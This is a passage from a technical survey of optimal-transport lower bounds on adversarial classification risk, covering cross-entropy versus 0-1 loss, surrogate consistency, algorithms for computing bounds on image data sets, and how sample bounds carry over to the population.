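| Row, equal masses, only neighbours can meet | 0.333 | 0.405 | 0.637 |

The conversion is exact when the best classifier can give every input the same guarantee. It fails when the classes are very unequal or when the 0-1 learner leaves some inputs with no guarantee. The fourth and sixth rows also show that the adversary's incentives depend on the loss. When one class makes up half of the data or more, moving examples from all three classes to the same input adds nothing to the 0-1 risk, but it raises the cross-entropy considerably because the learner must spread its probability over three labels.

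### A penalty in place of the hard constraint

The adversary's problem changes in a similar way. Suppose the loss depends only on the probability of the true class, ℓ(v, i) = β(v_i), where β is convex and non-increasing. If the adversary moves first, then at a location where the attacked classes have masses s_1, …, s_K, the learner divides one unit of probability among the classes to minimise Σ_i s_i β(v_i).

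Put a price a on each unit of probability. By Lagrangian duality, the learner's lowest loss is

max over a > 0 of { −a − Σ_i a φ(s_i/a) }, where φ(s) = −inf over t > 0 of { β(t)s + t }.

The prices at all locations together form the measure λ, and s_i/a becomes the density dν_i/dλ. This gives the second theorem of García Trillos and García Trillos, in which the value of the game is

−inf over λ, ν_1, …, ν_K of { λ(X) + Σ_i ∫ φ(dν_i/dλ) dλ + Σ_i C(μ_i, ν_i) }.

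For the 0-1 loss, β(t) = 1 − t, so β(t)s + t = s + t(1 − s). If s ≤ 1, the infimum is s and φ(s) = −s. If s > 1, the expression decreases without bound as t grows, so φ(s) = ∞. The infinite penalty restores the constraint ν_i ≤ λ. The −s terms sum to −1 because the attacked classes have total mass 1, and the value is again 1 − B\*.

For cross-entropy, −s log t + t is smallest at t = s, so φ(s) = s log s − s. The value becomes

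1 − inf over λ, ν_1, …, ν_K of { λ(X) + Σ_i KL(ν_i | λ) + Σ_i C(μ_i, ν_i) },

where KL(ν_i | λ) = ∫ log(dν_i/dλ) dν_i is a Kullback–Leibler term. It can be negative because ν_i and λ may have different masses.

The penalty would allow λ to fall below the mass of an attacked class, but the optimal λ never does. For a fixed attack, the best λ at each point is the largest class mass under the 0-1 loss and the sum of the class masses under cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, the density dν_i/dλ is therefore the probability of class i given the attacked input, and the adversary maximises the average entropy of the label given the attacked input, minus the transport cost.

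In the earlier example of three classes attacked at locations a, b and c, switching to cross-entropy raises the mass of λ from 0.60 to 1 and the learner's lowest loss from 0.40 to 0.775.

### The attack changes too

With finite transport costs, the best attack can depend on the loss. In the earlier example, class 1 has mass 0.6 at position 0, the other class has mass 0.4 at position 1, and moving a unit of mass a distance d costs d²/τ, with τ = 1. Under the 0-1 loss, the adversary moves 0.4 of each class to the midpoint and leaves the remaining 0.2 of class 1 at 0. Under cross-entropy, it moves all the mass to the overall mean, 0.4. This costs 0.6 · 0.16 + 0.4 · 0.36 = 0.24. Subtracting this from the cross-entropy loss of 0.673 gives a penalised value of 0.433.

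At τ = 0.4, no attack raises the 0-1 loss by more than its transport cost. Under cross-entropy, the adversary makes two mixtures, one at about 0.145 with 14.5% of class 2, and one at about 0.855 with 14.5% of class 1. The penalised value is about 0.104. For any finite cost, some attack raises the cross-entropy loss by more than its transport cost, because the entropy of a mixture rises infinitely steeply as the share of a second class increases from zero.

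### The softmax classifier

To recover the classifier, take the c-transform of the ceilings:

k_i(z) = inf over x of { h_i(x) + c(x, z) },

where x runs over the support of μ_i. This is the largest loss on class i at z that breaks no promise. For a general convex loss, the optimal classifier picks the probabilities v that minimise the largest of the differences ℓ(v, i) − k_i(z). For cross-entropy, this gives

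f_i(z) = exp(−k_i(z)) / Σ_j exp(−k_j(z)).

This is the softmax function, which most neural networks use to turn their final scores into probabilities, applied to the scores −k_i(z). The formula works because class i needs a probability of at least exp(−k_i(z)). The constraints ensure that these minimums add up to at most 1, so dividing by their sum never lowers them.

In the example with τ = 1, the ceilings are h_1 = 0.351 and h_2 = 0.556, and the classifier is a logistic curve, f_1(z) = 1/(1 + exp(2z − 1.205)). At position 0, it gives class 1 a probability of 77%, while the optimal classifier for the 0-1 loss gives it 100%. For a cost of d/τ, García Trillos and García Trillos note that each f_i changes at a rate of at most 1/τ.

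Cross-entropy also breaks some ties between classifiers with the same 0-1 loss. If two classes are equally frequent and an attacker with a hard budget can move their points to the same place, the 0-1 loss is the same for any guaranteed probabilities of the correct class that add up to 1, but cross-entropy is lowest only when both are ½.

### Losses between 0-1 and cross-entropy

The α-logarithmic losses, (1 − v_i^(1−α))/(1 − α) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1, form a family that includes the 0-1 loss at α = 0 and approaches cross-entropy as α tends to 1. In the barycenter problem, the Kullback–Leibler term becomes a Tsallis relative entropy of order q = 1/α,

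D_q(ν_i | λ) = ∫ [(dν_i/dλ)^(q−1) − 1]/(q − 1) dν_i.

As α goes to 0, q goes to infinity and the penalty hardens into the constraint ν_i ≤ λ.

Under the hard budget, the learner's problem for a finite data set is known in the optimisation literature as α-fair packing. Each data point has a guaranteed probability, and the guaranteed probabilities of points that can meet may add up to at most 1. The learner maximises the total utility of these probabilities, where α measures how quickly the benefit of raising a guarantee declines as the guarantee grows. A larger α favours points with low guarantees. The last column below shows this for three equally frequent classes in a row, where each outer class can meet only the middle one.

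| α | Loss at v = 0.5 | Loss at v = 0.1 | Loss at v = 0 | Guarantee for the middle class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0-1 loss) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.586 | 1.368 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.636 | 1.751 | 4 | 0.284 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0.693 | 2.303 | ∞ | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | ∞ | 0.414 |

For α < 1, the optimal classifier may assign probability 0 to a class. For α ≥ 1, it never does so where the classes compete, because the loss would be infinite. For α between 0 and 1, the loss increases with α, so a lower bound for one α also holds for every larger α up to 1, which is cross-entropy.

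García Trillos and García Trillos also derive an explicit classifier for the quadratic loss, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the vector with a 1 for the true class. This classifier, too, can give some classes probability 0. The penalty theorem doesn't apply directly to the quadratic loss because this loss also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

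### Bounds on synthetic data and images

Their first experiment draws 20 points for each of three classes from Gaussians in the plane with unit variance and means (−2, 2), (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The adversary can move each point a Euclidean distance of at most ε. The bounds rise with ε and with α. Once ε is large enough for the adversary to move all the points to the same place, the 0-1 bound is ⅔ and the cross-entropy bound is log 3 ≈ 1.099, about 65% higher. The simple conversion is exact in this case, since it turns ⅔ into log 3, so the new theory matters most at intermediate budgets or with unequal classes. At ε = 1, the optimal classifiers for the two losses differ by more than 0.1 only near the boundaries between the classes, where cross-entropy tends to give a point's own label more weight.

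The second experiment uses 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with α equal to 0, 0.75 and 1. It measures the hard budget in two ways, as Euclidean distance and as the largest change in any pixel. The bounds again increase with α. The runs allowed groups of at most two or three classes. The bounds remain valid under this restriction, but the cross-entropy bound cannot exceed log 2 or log 3, whereas four equally frequent classes would otherwise allow log 4 ≈ 1.386. With the pixel-wise distance, the solver did not converge for cross-entropy at large budgets. The bound for α = 0.75 can be used there instead, and it is tighter than the 0-1 bound.

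Neither experiment compares the bounds with trained networks. Bhagoji and colleagues did this in 2021 for two classes, labels 3 and 7, with 5,000 training images of each. Under Euclidean attacks, the lowest training cross-entropy stays at 0 up to a budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they compared it with the training losses of networks under AutoAttack:

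| Budget | Optimal | Adversarial training | Training with clipped soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.305 | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| 5.0 | 0.401 | 0.451 | 0.419 |

The soft labels are the probabilities from the optimal classifier, with a minimum for the correct class. A larger network also came closer, with a loss of 0.42 at budget 5.0. The gaps were much larger for the 0-1 loss. Since there is also a gap for the loss the networks were minimising, the choice of loss can't be the only cause of the gaps. AutoAttack may miss some attacks, so the true gaps could be larger.

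### Does a low surrogate loss mean few errors?

A surrogate loss replaces the 0-1 loss in training because it is easier to optimise. Counting errors afterwards requires turning the soft classifier into a hard one. With two classes, the learner computes a score u(x) and predicts class 1 where u(x) > 0. A margin loss is L(u) for points in class 1 and L(−u) for points in class 2. Cross-entropy has this form, with L(a) = log(1 + e^(−a)) and predicted probability f_1 = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) for class 1.

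A surrogate is consistent if, for every sequence of scores whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum, the 0-1 risk also approaches its minimum. Without an adversary, a convex L is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at 0. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proves that no convex surrogate is consistent for every data distribution when the adversary has a hard budget.

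The counterexample has two equally frequent classes, both uniform on the ball of radius ε around 0. The score is −1/n at 0 and 1/n everywhere else. The adversary can move every class 1 input to 0 and keep every class 2 input away from 0, so every input is misclassified, while a constant classifier would misclassify only half of them. Yet the surrogate risk is L(−1/n), which approaches L(0) as n grows, and L(0) is the minimum for a convex loss on identical classes.

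The failure comes from turning a soft classifier into a hard one. The probabilities in this sequence approach ½, so a classifier that draws labels at random from them has an adversarial risk close to the optimal ½. The same failure occurs with only two inputs of equal weight, at 0 and 1, and ε = ½, if the score is slightly negative at the midpoint and slightly positive elsewhere.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, find the exact condition for consistency on every distribution:

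inf over a of ½[L(a) + L(−a)] < L(0).

On an input with a fifty-fifty label, the loss L must favour a score away from 0, so the infimum of ½(L(a) + L(−a)) over scores a must be less than L(0). No convex loss satisfies this condition, because convexity makes the average at least L(0). The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(1 − a/ρ, 0)), satisfies it, since the infimum is ½ and L(0) = 1. A sigmoid loss shifted to the right also satisfies it.

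*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) states that no continuous surrogate is consistent under attack without assumptions on the data. The paper studies restricted classes of models, whereas Frank and Niles-Weed allow any measurable score, so this doesn't contradict the result for the continuous ρ-margin loss.

### When convex losses still work

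Cross-entropy can be consistent under attack for some distributions even though it isn't for all of them. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives the condition for data with a density. A surrogate that is consistent without an attack but fails the strict inequality is consistent under attack exactly when the best robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Uniqueness up to degeneracy means that for any two optimal regions A_1 and A_2, every set that contains A_1 ∩ A_2 and lies within A_1 ∪ A_2 is also optimal.

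An equivalent test is whether some optimal attack leaves no mass where the two classes are equally likely. For N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), the attacked densities are equal only at 0 when ε < 1, so cross-entropy is consistent. When ε = 1, they are equal everywhere and cross-entropy is not consistent. The theorem doesn't cover finite training sets, because they have no density. Exact ties between the classes are common in these sets because optimal attacks often pair inputs of equal weight.

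### How errors depend on the surrogate gap

Consistency does not give a rate of convergence. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) bounds the excess 0-1 risk, the amount by which a classifier's adversarial risk exceeds the lowest possible, in terms of its excess surrogate risk. All three bounds below assume a hard budget, two classes and a continuous, non-increasing L that tends to 0.

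If the lowest adversarial 0-1 risk is 0, the excess 0-1 risk is at most 1/L(0) times the excess surrogate risk. This is because the adversary can cause an error only by reaching a score at 0 or on the wrong side of it, where the surrogate loss is at least L(0). For cross-entropy, the factor is 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44.

The second bound allows a positive lowest risk. Let η\*(z) be the probability of class 1 given an attacked input z, and suppose that some optimal attack for the surrogate keeps η\* at least a distance a from ½ almost everywhere. Let L\*(η) be the lowest expected surrogate loss on an input that belongs to class 1 with probability η. If L\*(½ − a) < L(0), then

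excess 0-1 risk ≤ (3 + √5)/2 · (excess surrogate risk) / [L(0) − L\*(½ − a)].

For cross-entropy, the overall factor is about 5.3 at a = 0.45, 20 at a = 0.25 and 520 at a = 0.05. At a = 0.25, an excess cross-entropy of 0.05, similar to the training gap on Fashion-MNIST at budget 5.0, would give no guarantee about the 0-1 risk. For losses that satisfy the strict inequality of Frank and Niles-Weed, a = 0 is allowed and the bound holds for every distribution. The formula then gives a factor of 5.24 for the ρ-margin loss. Frank cites an earlier result with a factor of 1, so the general constant isn't the best possible.

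The condition applies to the attacked data, so clean data can satisfy it even when the adversary creates ties. It is not known in general which clean distributions prevent such ties. One simple distribution that does has two intervals separated by a gap of at least 2ε, with class 1 making up ¼ of the data on one interval and ¾ on the other. The adversary gains nothing by moving inputs, so a = ¼.

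The third bound covers cross-entropy and similar losses whenever the best robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy, even if η\* comes arbitrarily close to ½. It depends on how much of the attacked mass lies near a tie between the classes. For two Gaussians with equal variances and close enough means, the bound weakens as the budget approaches half the distance between the means. It is also very loose. With unit variances and means 1.4 apart, even without an attack (ε = 0), the bound falls below 1 only when the cross-entropy is within about a millionth of its minimum. Frank attributes one of the bound's constants to the method of proof and leaves open how far the bounds can be improved.

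## Computing the lower bounds on real data

There is no formula for the distribution of image data, so a bound has to be computed from a sample. Each of N labelled data points is given mass 1/N, so the class measures consist of finitely many points. Finding the lowest adversarial risk under a hard budget then becomes a finite optimisation problem. Its optimal value is a lower bound on the error that any classifier makes on those N points under the worst attack. This does not establish that the bound also holds for new data.

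### Two classes: matching and flow

Bhagoji and colleagues compute the two-class bound in three steps:

1. Measure the distance between every class 1 input and every class 2 input. With 2,000 images per class, this gives a table with 4 million entries.
2. Replace each distance by 0 if it is at most 2ε, which means that the pair conflicts, and by 1 otherwise.
3. Find the one-to-one assignment between the classes with the smallest total. Dividing this total by the number of pairs gives D, and the bound is ½(1 − D).

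In the earlier example with eight inputs on a line, three of the 16 entries are 0. The best assignment uses two of them, which gives the same bound of ¼ as before.

The zeros in the table are the edges of the conflict graph, so step 3 finds the largest set of edges that share no vertex. In this form the method also works when one class has more inputs than the other, and the bound is the number of matched pairs divided by N. The usual algorithm starts with any set of matched pairs and looks for a chain of swaps that adds one more pair. When no such chain is left, the matching is as large as possible.

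If the inputs have different masses, the matching problem becomes a maximum flow problem. A source sends each class 1 input at most that input's mass, any amount can flow from a class 1 input to a class 2 input that conflicts with it, and each class 2 input sends at most its mass to a sink. The maximum flow equals the lowest adversarial risk. The inputs that an optimal classifier gets wrong under attack are the set with the least total mass whose removal stops the flow.

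### Listing the groups that can meet

With more than two classes, the adversary can also gather larger groups of inputs, with each input from a different class. If each of K classes has n points, there are (K choose k)·n^k candidate groups of size k. The table gives the totals for ten classes with 100 points each.

| Largest group allowed | Candidate groups | Highest risk the bound can reach |
|---|---|---|
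| 2 | 451,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 120 million | 66.7% |
| 4 | 21 billion | 75% |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 90% |

Most candidate groups are infeasible at a small budget because the ε-balls around their points have no common point. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, by García Trillos, Jacobs, Kim and Werenski, gives an algorithm that finds the feasible groups without trying every candidate. If the balls of a group have a common point, so do the balls of every subset. The algorithm therefore starts with single points and builds groups of size k by merging two feasible groups of size k − 1 that share k − 2 points, then checks whether each merged group fits in a ball of radius ε.

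The difficulty of this check depends on the distance. If the budget limits the change in each pixel, the balls are boxes with parallel sides. Such boxes all share a point whenever every two of them do, so checking pairs is enough. Checking pairs is not enough under Euclidean distance, as in the example of the triangle with sides of length 1.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the radius r of the sphere through all the points, computed from only the distances between them. If M is the matrix of squared distances and s is the sum of all the entries of its inverse, then r² = 1/(2s). For the triangle, s = 3/2 and r = 1/√3. If a triangle has an obtuse angle, this sphere is larger than the smallest ball containing the points, whose diameter is the longest side.

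### The linear programme

Let w(r) be the mass that the adversary takes from each point in group r. The generalised barycenter problem becomes

minimise Σ_r w(r), subject to Σ_{r containing x} w(r) = mass of x for every data point x, and w ≥ 0.

The bound is 1 minus the minimum. There is one unknown per group and one equation per data point. For the triangle with masses 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, where only pairs can meet, these are the equations solved earlier for a, b and c.

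The dual has one unknown q(x) for each data point x, the learner's guarantee at that point, and the guarantees in each group must sum to at most 1. A solver usually returns both the primal and dual solutions, so a single run gives the bound, an optimal attack and an optimal classifier.

A linear programme always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero unknowns than equations, so some optimal attack uses at most N groups. For 1,000 images, that is at most 1,000 of the 10²⁰ candidate groups, but the solver has to find them.

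### Truncation to small groups

The simplest remedy is to leave out all groups with more than L points. All K classes stay in the problem, but the adversary can move points from at most L of them to the same place. This restricts the adversary, so the computed risk cannot rise and remains a valid lower bound.

Dai and colleagues interpret truncation as a game in which the adversary must give the learner a list of L classes, including the true one, along with the altered input. The list reveals the true class when L = 1 and contains no information when L = K.

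How much the bound falls depends on how much the best attack relies on large groups. Any group of k points can be replaced by all of its subgroups of size L, with equal weights, since these can meet too. This raises the mass that the learner classifies correctly by a factor of k/L. Hence

loss from truncation ≤ Σ_{k>L} (k/L − 1) · (mass of λ on groups of size k),

where λ is the covering measure from an optimal solution without truncation. If the three equally frequent classes of the triangle can all meet, λ has mass ⅓ at the centre. Allowing only pairs therefore lowers the bound by at most ½ · ⅓ = ⅙. The actual fall, from ⅔ to ½, is exactly that.

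The bound also can't exceed 1 − 1/L, shown in the last column of the table above, because the learner gets at least one point in L right in every group. The ceilings of log 2 and log 3 in the truncated cross-entropy experiments of García Trillos and García Trillos arise for the same reason.

Below the ceiling, truncation often leaves the bound unchanged, even when there are many large groups. On CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million triples and 10 million groups of four, but including them didn't change the bound. The dual explains how this can happen. Suppose the pairs-only problem has an optimal solution in which every guarantee is 0 or 1. Every two points in a larger group conflict, so at most one of them can have a guarantee of 1, and the group's constraint already holds. Truncation to pairs is thus exact whenever a hard classifier is optimal for the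 truncated problem. Larger groups can matter only when the pairs-only problem requires fractional guarantees. In a test with three Gaussian classes and a large budget, Dai and colleagues found that most guarantees were near ½ with pairs only, and that adding triples moved some of them to about ⅓ or ⅔.

The loss from truncation can also shrink as the budget grows. *An Optimal Transport Approach* describes six points in three classes, arranged as a triangle with sides of length 1 inside a larger triangle. Each inner corner is about 2.02 from its partner in the outer triangle. For ε between 0.577 and 1.010, the best attack merges the three inner points and forces a risk of ⅓, while merging only pairs gives ¼. Just above 1.010, the attack can merge each inner point with its outer partner. These three pairs include all six points and force a risk of ½, so truncation to pairs loses nothing.

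In the paper's experiments with 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bounds from pairs and from triples were nearly identical for risks below 0.3. With 50 images from each of four classes, the full problem was small enough to solve, and in almost all cases the bound from pairs alone matched its value up to a risk of about 0.3.

### The Sinkhorn method

A linear programme with tens of millions of groups is slow even after truncation. The second method in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* adds the term η Σ_r w(r)(log w(r) − 1) to the objective. This entropy term spreads the mass over many groups, and the solution takes the form

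w(r) = exp((Σ_{x in r} g(x) − 1)/η)

for every group that can meet. The unknowns are now the numbers g(x), one for each data point instead of one for each group. The algorithm finds them as follows:

1. Set every g(x) to 0 and compute the weights w(r).
2. For each class, compare the mass that the groups take from each point with the mass that the point has.
3. Choose the class with the largest mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each of its points, add η times the logarithm of the true mass divided by the mass taken. Each group contains at most one point of this class, so the class now matches exactly.
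4. Recompute the weights, which may upset the other classes, and repeat until the total mismatch is below a chosen tolerance.
5. Scale down the groups at any point that is still overused, and put leftover mass into groups of one.

Step 5 turns the result into an attack that the adversary could carry out, so 1 − Σ_r w(r) is a valid lower bound. It is usually a little below the value from the linear programme because the entropy term keeps some mass in groups that the best attack wouldn't use. For example, if two points from different classes each have mass ½ and the adversary can move them to the same place, the exact risk is 0.5. The method gives 0.299 for η = 0.5 and 0.495 for η = 0.1.

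A smaller η gives a more accurate result but needs more iterations, and below about 0.01 the exponentials cause numerical problems. The paper recommends values close to 0.01. On six synthetic classes with 100 points each, even η = 0.1 gave a result close to the exact truncated value.

To come within δ of the truncated optimum, the method needs a number of operations of order

L²K² · (number of groups) · log(Kn)/δ².

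The cost is therefore proportional to the number of groups, apart from the other factors, whereas the paper's worst-case estimate for the linear programme grows with the cube of that number. For ten classes of 100 points, it compares them like this:

| Method | No truncation | Groups of at most 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | 100³⁰ | 100⁹ |
| Sinkhorn | 100¹⁰ | 100³ |

These figures assume that every group can meet, which is far from true at small budgets. But the number of groups that can meet tends to rise sharply once ε passes certain thresholds. In the experiments on images, the linear programme had to be stopped at large budgets, while the Sinkhorn method could continue.

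### Adding groups as needed

Truncation is a poor choice when many classes overlap. *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (Penka, 2024) allows groups of any size without listing them all. The method starts with single points and solves the linear programme for the current list. It then creates new groups from those that carry mass in the solution, either by adding a point from another class or by exchanging one point for another, and solves the longer programme. These steps repeat. Every intermediate solution is a possible attack, so the method gives a valid lower bound whenever it stops.

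For a hard budget, Penka adds every new group that fits into a ball of radius ε. Under a squared-distance cost, every group has a finite cost, so this test rules out no groups. The dual solution provides a better test, which adds a group only if the current guarantees at its points add up to more than 1 plus its gathering cost, because the learner's solution then violates a constraint missing from the list. With this test, the list can stay at about three times the number of data points.

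On 1,000 points from ten heavily overlapping Gaussian classes, an exhaustive search found nearly 10 million groups at ε = 0.28. The genetic search, limited to 300 seconds, came within 1% of the exact risk at every budget. Penka also used 3,000 test images from 30 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a data set of small photographs. At a Euclidean budget of 5.4, groups had up to 11 members and the exhaustive search took about 45 minutes. The genetic search again came within 1%, but it did not converge at larger budgets.

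Penka writes that truncation would significantly underestimate the risk on both data sets. This doesn't contradict the results for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which concern budgets with a low optimal risk. When the attack is strong enough, the risk on the Gaussian data reaches 88.1%, the share of points outside the largest class, while a lower bound computed from pairs alone can't exceed 50%.

### The hypergraph method and an upper bound

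Dai and colleagues independently arrived at the same linear programme, starting from the learner's perspective. They extend the conflict graph to a hypergraph, in which an edge joins any group of two or more inputs that can all be replaced by the same input. The transport formulation is more general because it covers continuous distributions and finite transport costs, but the hypergraph formulation is more elementary and works with any set of permitted replacements for each input.

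They also test a cheaper bound that needs only the two-class problems. If a_ij is the lowest risk when only classes i and j are present, the bound is

max over s of Σ_{i,j} (frequency of class i) · a_ij · s_ij,

where s is a symmetric matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows each add up to 1. In terms of hints, the adversary has to name a rival class before seeing the image. That can be a severe handicap. Suppose three classes have two equally heavy points each, and every class has one point in conflict with each of the other two classes. Three disjoint pairs force a risk of ½. But in each two-class problem only one pair among four points conflicts, so every a_ij is ¼, and so is the bound. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 this bound was much looser than truncation, although it was the only one that Dai and colleagues could compute at larger budgets.

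Their most useful addition is an upper bound, which limits how far the truncated value can be from the truth. A hard classifier can protect any set of inputs in which no two conflict. The heaviest such set is NP-hard to find, but a random procedure gives a decent one: draw inputs at random with chosen weights, and keep an input if it turns up before any input that conflicts with it. If input v has mass p_v and weight w_v, the expected mass of the set is

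Σ_v p_v w_v/(w_v + total weight of the inputs that conflict with v).

At least one conflict-free set has at least this mass, so the lowest risk of a hard classifier is at most 1 minus this number. For the triangle with equal weights, the formula gives a mass of ⅓, so the bound equals the hard-classifier optimum of ⅔.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to the full training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the weights from the pairs-only solution. The upper and lower bounds nearly coincide at small Euclidean budgets. They begin to diverge at budgets of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, where the upper bound rises steeply. Larger groups and soft predictions can't make much difference below those budgets.

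### Bounds for images beside trained networks

Bhagoji and colleagues made the first comparison with networks in 2019, using 2,000 training images for each of labels 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained networks adversarially and attacked them with PGD on the same images. Under Euclidean attacks, the networks' errors were above the bound on all three data sets. Training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, training failed even though the task was still possible. The 2021 cross-entropy calculation for the same two labels gave a lowest loss of 0 well beyond a budget of 1.5, so some classifier gets all the images right at that budget.

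When the budget limits the change in each pixel, the bound is less informative. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it is almost always 0 until the budget reaches 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The bound then jumps to ½, because the adversary can turn every image the same grey. Adversarial training worked for budgets up to 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the bound is positive only above 0.2, while the defences of the time had been shown to work only up to 0.1.

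The gap between the trained networks' error and the lowest possible error was wider with three classes than with two. Dai and colleagues used 1,000 images per class, for digits 1, 4 and 7 in MNIST and for planes, birds and ships in CIFAR-10. They trained networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. On CIFAR-10, at a budget where the lowest possible error is close to 0, the networks' error was near 0.6, compared with 0.667 for always predicting the same class.

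For all ten classes, Dai and colleagues also looked up the best certified models on a leaderboard. A certified model comes with a proof that its error under attack stays below a stated level. The last row of the table adds a newer result from the convex-network training of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, described earlier.

| Data set, ten classes | Euclidean budget | Lowest possible error on the training images | Error of a robust model | Year |
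|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 27% (certified) | 2023 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 44% (certified) | 2023 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 60% (certified) | 2023 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 80% (certified) | 2023 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0 | 42.3% (AutoAttack) | 2026 |

The 2019 and 2023 figures don't describe current models. The 2026 figure isn't a record for current networks either, because the experiment compared training methods, and its smaller budget rules out a direct comparison with the rows above it. Certified errors are upper limits, so a certified model's true error may be lower than the table shows, whereas AutoAttack errors are only lower limits.

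### What a gap can mean

The bound is 0 whenever every two training images from different classes are more than 2ε apart. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training image then makes no errors on the training set under attack, because an altered image is within ε of its original and further than ε from every image of another class. This classifier has only memorised the training set and may do badly on new images, so a bound of 0 does not show that robust classification of new images is possible.

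If the network's error and the bound are computed on the same training images, as in the 2019 experiments and the three-class experiments, a shortage of data can't explain the gap between them, because some classifier reaches the bound on exactly those images. Either the network's architecture can't represent that classifier or the training procedure doesn't find it. Dai and colleagues tried larger networks, which helped only a little at small budgets and not at all at larger ones. This suggests that the training procedure is the problem, though it doesn't rule out the architecture.

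If the network's error comes from new images, a third explanation is that it had too few training images to learn a robust rule that generalises. A fourth is that no such rule exists, but this can't be seen from the sample. Suppose two classes have the same distribution, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. No classifier can do better than 50% accuracy at any budget ε. Two random points from this distribution are typically about 78 apart. With 5,000 points per class, almost certainly no two are within 70 of each other, so the computed bound is 0 for every ε up to 35.

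The same effect lowers the bounds for image classes, even though they aren't identical Gaussians. In a high-dimensional space, a sample contains few of the pairs of nearby images from different classes that the adversary relies on, and subsampling to 100 images per class leaves even fewer. Even a very close approximation can miss a conflict, as Kim and Kwon's example with diamond-shaped balls showed.

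A clearly positive bound is more informative, because on average a sample understates the population's lowest risk. Computing the bound also takes much less computation than a series of adversarial training runs. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* recommends using it to choose the budget ε before training, and treats a lowest possible risk of 20% as a sign that ε is too large.

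## From a finite sample to the population

A bound computed from a set of images holds for those images. Whether it carries over to new ones depends on how the value of the game changes when a random sample replaces the data distribution μ. Let μ^n be the distribution that puts mass 1/n on each of n labelled inputs drawn independently from μ, and let R\*(μ) = 1 − B\* be the value of the game. The algorithms for real data compute R\*(μ^n) rather than R\*(μ), the value for the data distribution.

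### A lower bound that survives sampling

The learner's dual gives

R\*(μ) = inf over g of { 1 − Σ_i ∫ g_i dμ_i },

where g runs over the admissible potentials with values between 0 and 1. Each expression in braces is linear in μ, so R\* is concave, and the average of R\*(μ^n) over all samples is at most R\*(μ). The sample value is too low on average because the learner can fit its potentials to the accidents of the sample.

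Redrawing one of the n inputs changes each expression in braces by at most 1/n, so it changes R\*(μ^n) by at most 1/n too. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far such a quantity strays from its mean, and gives

P( R\*(μ^n) ≥ R\*(μ) + t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

For n = 10,000 and t = 0.0122, the right-hand side is 5%. If the computed bound on 10,000 independently drawn images is 20%, then with 95% confidence no classifier gets below 18.8% on the population. This guarantee holds in every dimension and for every cost, including the hard budget. Inferring a low population value from a low sample value is much harder to justify.

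### A jump under the hard budget

Kim and Kwon's example with diamond-shaped balls illustrates the difficulty. Three equally frequent classes lie at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the horizontal and vertical differences, and the balls have radius ε = 1. The balls around the first two points share the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but those around the last two touch only at the origin, so all three classes can meet only there.

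In the earlier example, shifting class 3 outwards by 1/n isolates it and lowers the risk from ⅔ to ⅓. As n grows, the shifted data converge to the original data, but the risk stays at ⅓ instead of approaching ⅔, so the hard-budget risk is discontinuous.

A sequence of optimal attacks can also converge to an attack that is not optimal. For every n, one optimal attack puts classes 1 and 2 at (½, ½) and leaves class 3 where it is. The limit of these attacks forces an error of only ⅓ on the original data.

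Kim and Kwon add that the robust classifiers don't converge, because a robust classifier for the original data must give every class probability ⅓ at the origin. That reason isn't quite right when the classes are equally frequent, since always answering "class 1" also has a risk of ⅔. But convergence does fail with frequencies 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A robust classifier for the shifted data has to divide all its probability at the origin between classes 1 and 2. On the original data the adversary can also move class 3 there, so this classifier has a risk of 0.7, while always answering "class 3" has a risk of 0.6.

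If no point shifts by more than δ, an adversary with budget ε on the shifted data can force at least the error it could force on the original data with budget ε − δ, and at most the error it could force there with budget ε + δ. As δ goes to 0, the risk therefore converges at every budget where the original risk is continuous in ε. This excludes at most countably many budgets, as in the comparison of open and closed balls. In the example, the risk jumps only at ε = 1. With ε = 1.01, all three classes can still meet for every n ≥ 50, and the risk is ⅔.

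The same argument applies to random samples, because all but a vanishing share of a large sample matches the population up to small shifts. So the hard-budget risk of a sample converges to that of the population at all but countably many budgets. The argument doesn't establish a rate, and convergence could be arbitrarily slow.

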